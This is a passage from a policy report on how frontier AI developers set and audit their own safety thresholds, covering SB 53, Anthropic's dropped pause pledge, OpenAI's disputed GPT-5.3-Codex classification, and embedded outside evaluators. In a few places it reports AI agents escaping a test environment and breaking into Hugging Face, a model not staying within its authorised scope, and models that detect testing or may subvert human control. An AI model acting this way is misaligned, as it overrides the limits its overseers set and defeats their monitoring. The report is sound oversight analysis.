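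Regulators and customers cannot easily compare these levels. A model could count as High under OpenAI's framework and fall below the nearest threshold in Anthropic's without either company making a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a disagreement over how to read one safeguard. OpenAI had classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. At that level, the framework required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety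 research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and pointed to its explanation in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

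The outcome depends partly on how long-range autonomy is tested. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

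OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, ran the tests and decided that the model had passed. SB 53 lets a court reject that interpretation, and the company's explanation would be weak evidence if it first appeared on the day of release. But if the court found the wording truly ambiguous, the good-faith exception would probably protect OpenAI's statements about compliance. The exception does not cover failure to follow the framework itself, so the attorney general would have a better case on that ground.

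### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this pledge.

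Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what all leading developers do. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

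Anthropic also had trouble applying its old thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. The assessments had become more subjective than the company liked. The rewritten policy asks for a strong argument that a model is safe and, in most cases, no longer specifies in advance which tests or safeguards would be enough.

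Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model at CB-2, it recommends that developers be able to keep even well-funded attackers from misusing or stealing the model. Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as those it already uses at CB-1, applied to more kinds of request. The company will follow its industry recommendations more closely if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

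Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might revise it if competitors made no similar commitments. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He thought that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work.

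In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi credited Anthropic for announcing the change openly. He still considered it a broken promise that people had relied on, and expected it to make future agreements between laboratories and governments harder.

Anthropic's argument has force if its competitors would overtake it during a pause. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none pauses. The argument therefore supports a common rule for all developers better than it supports letting each company set its own. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, draws a similar conclusion and asks governments to take legal authority to block dangerous deployments.

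### What the law could have done about the change

SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pledge, but the pledge was in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law does not require. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, and in the post announcing it, the company described the Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary safety policy". The attorney general could therefore not have treated the rewrite of the policy as a departure from the framework required by SB 53.

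The pledge would have had only a little more protection inside the statutory framework:

| Situation | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The pledge is only in a voluntary policy, and the company drops it openly | No breach of the framework duty |
| The pledge is in the framework, and the company removes it before it applies | Lawful if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days |
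| The pledge is in the framework, and the company continues development when it should pause | Breach, with a penalty |
| The company keeps the pledge in writing but has privately decided to ignore it | Probably a misleading statement about how it manages risk, but hard to prove without a whistleblower |

Anthropic correctly claimed in its post that the law keeps companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly", though a company can still abandon them publicly, as Anthropic did.

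A developer can also write the exception into the framework from the start. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. If it lowered its safeguards after meeting those conditions, it would still be following its framework, so the attorney general could not penalise it for a breach.

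A legislature could close part of this gap by requiring developers to give notice before changing a threshold, or by applying the old threshold to any model already in training when the threshold changes. Either rule would stop a developer from moving a threshold just as a model reached it, but the developer could still weaken its thresholds for later models.

### The decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

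OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it called Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model gradually. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

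OpenAI made each of these decisions itself. No US statute required it to classify the model as Critical, and none prohibited releasing a model at that level. Once OpenAI did so classify the model, SB 53 required it to apply the safeguards its framework prescribed for Critical models. If it had released Astra without them, the attorney general could have sued. A lower classification would have brought lighter duties, and to challenge it, officials would have had to show that OpenAI had misapplied its own criteria.

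Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was also the company's own decision, as no US law made release depend on such a test. The High and Critical levels measure what a model can do, whereas these tests concerned whether it did only what people had authorised. A company that followed only its capability levels could have released the model with the safeguards for its level.

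On 30 November, Anthropic made a broader decision to pause the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that chief executive Dario Amodei wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its duty to pause, but a revision in April made clear that it could still choose to. The announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, and Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

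These decisions are some evidence that companies will sometimes give up a release without a legal duty to do so. They are weaker evidence that the rest of the industry will do the same, since a company that stops voluntarily can resume whenever it likes. The public also cannot check whether a company applied a consistent standard if it did not publish one beforehand.

### The case for letting developers write the thresholds

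Developers know their models better than anyone else and can revise a threshold much faster than a legislature can. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. A statute with the 2023 thresholds would now require companies to use tests that no longer distinguish one model from another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, partly to leave room for innovation while reducing material risks.

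Published thresholds also give outsiders a standard to hold developers to. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a specific breach because OpenAI had published its rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in part because it makes companies publicly accountable for their commitments, with financial penalties.

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if it misleads people. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that break the commitments in September's White House accord. California is trying something similar under its general unfair competition law. Its attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over security failures during internal testing and called the company's safety promises deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes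 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, but no separate claim under SB 53. No court has ruled on either claim.

Government thresholds can also be worse than a company's if officials keep them secret, because a company can at least plan for a threshold it wrote itself. A June executive order set up a process in which developers give federal agencies access to models before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises it for having no published criteria or defined timelines. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that not even the administration knew what a company had to do to get approval.

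### The case against it

A company that must obey a threshold has an interest in where it is set. In the 2024 revision of its policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ended. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The delay was trivial and the reason for the extension sensible, but the company relaxed a deadline after missing it.

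The timing of another change looks worse. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next tier of models, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor. An outside regulator might have agreed, but it would at least have asked why the company needed the change just before the release.

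Competition also gives companies a reason to set lenient thresholds. A company that does so can release its model sooner than a stricter competitor while complying with the same law. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as a low floor because a company can adopt any safety plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

More detailed frameworks would help with some of these problems. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues) treats the level of detail as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. A vague framework is hard to enforce, while a very detailed one can force a company to keep using an outdated test or amend the document every few weeks. California could ask for precision on the points most likely to be disputed: the evidence that shows a model has crossed a threshold,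 the safeguards that must then be in place, and who may grant an exception. It could leave developers more freedom in choosing tests. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to settle whether high cyber capability was enough to require the safeguards before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

A detailed threshold can still be lenient. On 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such standards are compatible with company frameworks, because developers could still set stricter thresholds and choose how to meet the baseline. They would also answer part of Anthropic's argument about competition, since every developer the law covers would have to meet the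 same minimum.

The proposal is not yet law. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. Legislators would then have to decide who writes the baseline, and most of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies it would bind. Several contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California emergency office that receives developers' risk reports.

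## Evaluators hired from outside the company

A developer that tests its own model has a reason to find few problems, because a worrying result can delay a release or oblige the company to add safeguards. The testers also work for the people who want to sell the model. Even honest testers may stop looking once the results seem good enough, and outsiders cannot see how many prompts they tried or which findings they left out of the summary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare this to companies "checking their own homework". They doubt that more disclosure would solve the problem, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and only experts can interpret them.

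Outsiders have tested some models before release for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has used outside testers since GPT-4 and lists their tests of GPT-5 for deception, hacking, long autonomous tasks and the planning of laboratory experiments. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. An outside evaluator may hesitate to criticise a developer that chooses it, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, even though it does not profit from the model's release.

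### Outside testing under the Code of Practice

Among the EU and US texts now in force, only the EU's Code of Practice calls for outsiders to test the model itself. Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory that carries out a full assessment must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions.

The signatory does not need outside evaluators if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. That status depends largely on benchmarks the company runs itself, so weak internal testing can also allow the company to avoid external testing.

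A signatory is also excused if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is reasonable while there are so few evaluators. METR, which tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Some tests are also expensive. One evaluator said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a proper test of hacking ability would require him to buy unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

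A company could also use the exception after only a half-hearted search. It could offer two weeks of access on terms that no serious evaluator would sign, then report that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office could guard against this by asking to see the terms and the replies, and the Commission can appoint experts for its own evaluations.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

An earlier version of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis. Illinois took up the idea in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

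According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and, as Cooley adds, must be free of the conflicts of interest that the Act specifies. Its report must conclude whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

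The auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the Act and whether its internal controls work, but does not have to test a model. If a developer's framework requires only a weak virology quiz, the auditor can confirm that staff ran it and report full compliance. If staff skipped the quiz, the auditor should find out, whereas California's attorney general would probably need a tip from an employee. The Illinois audit makes it much harder for a company to break its own rules unnoticed, but does little to fix rules that are too weak.

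The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but none are settled for frontier AI frameworks, so the first auditors will have to devise much of the method themselves. Cooley warns developers that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between written policies and actual practice, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. If a company uses privilege to withhold its most candid documents, the auditor will learn less.

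A yearly audit may also be too slow. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. If a company revises its policy as often as Anthropic does, an annual report could describe rules the company has already replaced. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would require two audits a year, which would reveal skipped tests sooner but would not improve the quality of the tests.

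### California's designated evaluators

Two laws California enacted in September 2026 regulate the evaluators themselves. AB 1405 covers auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and SB 813 gives the higher status of independent verification organization to auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk.

The text of SB 813 on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for this status. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the company it assesses. It must also set up procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of misleading audit reports, conflicts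 of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the standards.

According to another California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have had a state commission publish both minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards for auditors to apply. The signed law mainly addresses who is fit to evaluate, and lets the evaluators propose their methods.

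SB 813 lets an evaluator accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the evaluator may still fear losing the next contract. Suppose it earns 40 percent of its income from one developer and believes a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 25 percentage points. The harsh report would then reduce its expected income by a tenth, even though the contract complies with the law.

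The law also states that no company has to hire such an organization as a condition of developing or operating a model in California. A company might still hire one to reassure customers and insurers, or because a court could take the audit into account.

Later in September, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). Its preamble cites AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. He told agencies to speed up work on both laws and convened experts to recommend stronger ones, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

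### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Until recently, external evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this comes too late. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before the public sees it. The danger depends as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. And models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, wants evaluators embedded in the company, with continuing access to its models and staff.

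Apollo would benefit from the arrangement it recommends, but an incident in July supports its argument. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made the same commitment and spoke of "employee-like access". Neither promise was part of a law or contract. On 29 September six companies signed the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House is considering whether to give the voluntary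 accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

The accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The "or" means that a company could satisfy the clause by having an accounting firm check its internal controls, without any testing of a model. At a meeting on 3 December, described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. This wording comes closer to testing, but the White House statement sets no minimum for the auditor's access or independence.

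### The contracts so far

In September Anthropic announced that it was working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business. On 15 October it added METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the four projects at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the plans for the other two.

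| Developer and evaluator | Subject | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six METR staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow scope; Anthropic must approve publication |
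| Anthropic and Faculty | Model evaluations, adversarial tests and whether models behave as intended | Early stage, with less access than METR |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
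| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor its models | METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's project at OpenAI shows how an embedded evaluation can work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo will examine four such claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their written reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI is to provide intermediate versions of its models, training data, monitoring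 records and the computing power for independent tests. Specific claims give evaluators a clear target and make it harder for a company to claim success in vague terms, but evaluators could still miss a danger that no claim covers.

Critics found that OpenAI's contracts fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships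 over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledges METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but these details come from the published terms. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but considers the promise unmet. He notes that OpenAI ties the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's announcement as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the accord.

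The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, because an ordinary employee can talk to any colleague and follow a lead from one team to another. It is still far more access than most outside testers had a year earlier, when they typically received a nearly finished model. METR's access at Anthropic comes closer to the original promise, though it still excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture.

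### Who may publish

Developers have a legitimate reason to control some of what evaluators publish, because the details that explain a risk may also be trade secrets, but they can also use that control to hide a bad result. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication during negotiations, although Anthropic later became more open.

Anthropic is now developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access with similar publication rights.

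A right to challenge redactions publicly is valuable even if the evaluator cannot reveal what the company removed. If METR wrote that a deleted paragraph was essential to its conclusion, readers would know to trust the published version less. METR's terms have improved quickly. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI could block any conclusion that depended on confidential information. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which reviewed several companies, the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

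Apollo's contract has a more restrictive rule for what employees say. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that his team switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from system logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company the most control when written evidence is missing, which is when interviews are most useful.

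*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly allow this time so that attackers cannot exploit a flaw before the company repairs it. The argument is weaker if the problem is a bad management decision, because outsiders cannot exploit it and a delay mainly protects the company's reputation.

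Evaluators need enough time to make use of even generous access. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

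### Who pays

METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units they charge for. CNBC reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable because commitments are promises of money, but METR clearly does not depend on fees from the companies it evaluates.

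METR does depend on AI companies' cooperation. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits for its models for the Hugging Face investigation. The credits are worth less than 1 percent of METR's new commitments, so METR could have afforded to buy them, but a smaller evaluator might not. The credits paid for a model from the same family as the agents that had carried out the attack. If models from one family share blind spots, such a model may miss what the agents did wrong.

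Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR takes no fees, but it still faces this pressure because a developer that dislikes a report can refuse access next time. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who authored AB 1405, has heard the same from other evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asks what they avoid saying to keep their access.

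Other evaluators have closer financial ties to the developers. Anthropic pays Faculty directly and justifies this by the urgency of the work, although it thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's advice may help OpenAI train safer models, but a regulator should give it less weight as independent evidence than METR's or Apollo's.

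### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The researchers and the company disagree about the reason.

Korbak says that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really dismissed for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any intellectual property. Wang warned that colleagues who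 raise concerns or work closely with outsiders could be dismissed next.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled such information outside established procedures. OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators.

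The public evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it means, and the researchers cannot prove the company's motive. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, since METR is among the four evaluators OpenAI announced in November.

Whichever account is true, employees will tell an evaluator less if they do not know what they are allowed to say. Apollo's list of approved employees reduces that uncertainty for the people on it but discourages everyone else from talking. A contract could instead list the few subjects that are off limits and protect employees who answer questions about anything else. Newsom's expert group addresses part of the problem by recommending that California extend its protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees.

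### How much confidence an audit can give

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the organisation.

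At AAL-3 the auditor would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 it could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic appears to come closest to AAL-2, since it combines broad access with a review of the company's practices. Apollo's project goes beyond ordinary pre-release testing, but it is nearer to AAL-1 because it relies on OpenAI to confirm what employees say. SB 315 requires an expert, independent auditor but does not specify a level of assurance. Two developers in Illinois could therefore publish equally favourable reports based on very different amounts of checking.

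The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, argues that developers should be able to use outside assessments flexibly. There is a practical case for this, since evaluators are scarce, and a biosecurity specialist may add a great deal to a test of weapons knowledge, while rerunning an automated benchmark adds little. But a developer that decides where to use outsiders can also keep them away from the areas where it has most to hide. A law could require outside testing of the gravest risks but leave the method flexible.

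Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors then find it harder to persuade companies to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, expects that without strong legal requirements companies will stage tests to reassure the public. Both views are plausible, and much depends on how the law defines the minimum. An auditor who only has to confirm that a document exists will probably do no more, but even the minimum would be useful if the law required auditors to investigate a specific risk with full access.

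The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its guidelines for policymakers call for a wide range of expertise, including cybersecurity, physical safety, privacy and mental health. They also recommend that auditors examine incentives inside the company. A bonus for meeting a release date, for example, may explain why a test was skipped.

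### Assigned auditors, pooled fees and an overseer

In November California's Government Operations Agency published a report prepared in consultation with Newsom's expert group and the state's emergency office. It recommends that California license independent verification organizations and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, these organizations would turn state safety standards into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Large developers would have to accept this oversight, which would make something close to embedded evaluation compulsory. The legislature would first have to pass a law.

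The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies pick their own. Suppose any one auditor has a 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing a company with serious failings. If the company can approach four auditors who judge independently and hire the most favourable, the chance that at least one would clear it is 34 percent (1 − 0.9^4). With an assigned auditor, the chance stays at 10 percent. However, officials would need to know each auditor's skills, because a random choice could send a privacy specialist to assess a biological risk.

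Assigning an evaluator to a company does not settle who pays for the evaluation. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares paid audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments put money into a common pool, an idea Anthropic also supports. Her organisation's proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators. The California report proposes a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, but the money would go to a public computing service, so auditors would depend on their clients as much as before.

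A pool protects an evaluator's income after a harsh report, but not its access. In a September letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators called for companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff and full editorial control. A company could still exclude one critical group, but the others would probably notice, and it could hardly exclude them all without attracting attention. If a law guaranteed licensed evaluators access, they would not need the company's goodwill.

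Placing several evaluation groups at every developer would require many more evaluators. METR has six people at Anthropic. If it sent six to each of the six companies that signed the accord, it would need 36 people, or most of its staff. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, expects an influx of capital. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, has already grown this year from eight employees to about 30.

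Rapid growth makes poor audits more likely, which is why Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors". They would base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. A similar non-profit body for AI could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of the body's standards. They also recommend standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. Cooling-off periods would make auditors more independent, but would further reduce the small number of people available to do the work. The oversight body would need some of the same people, since only inspectors who understand frontier models can tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

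## Evaluation by governments

Evaluators who work inside a company by invitation can lose their access if the company dislikes a report. A government can avoid this problem by giving itself a legal right to test models. The European Commission has had such a right since 2 August 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US federal government can usually test only what developers agree to show them, apart from models that anyone can download.

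### The steps of an EU evaluation

Article 92 of the AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information the provider has supplied is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, but only in models with systemic risk, and "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel. The words "in particular" suggest that it does not have to wait for an alert.

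A typical case would run as follows:

1. The Commission asks the provider for documents and other information.
2. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.
3. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It does not need the Board's consent.
4. The Commission decides whether to use its own staff or appoint independent experts.
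5. The Commission requests access to the model. It must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusing.
6. The evaluators test the model.

An investigation of systemic risk can skip the information request, because only the compliance ground depends on insufficient information.

Article 92 provides for access through application programming interfaces (APIs, which let one program send requests to another) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission specified that this can include the model's weights (its learned parameters), the servers that host it, and its internal state while it runs, which evaluators may inspect and modify. Access can be as broad as that of the provider's own employees.

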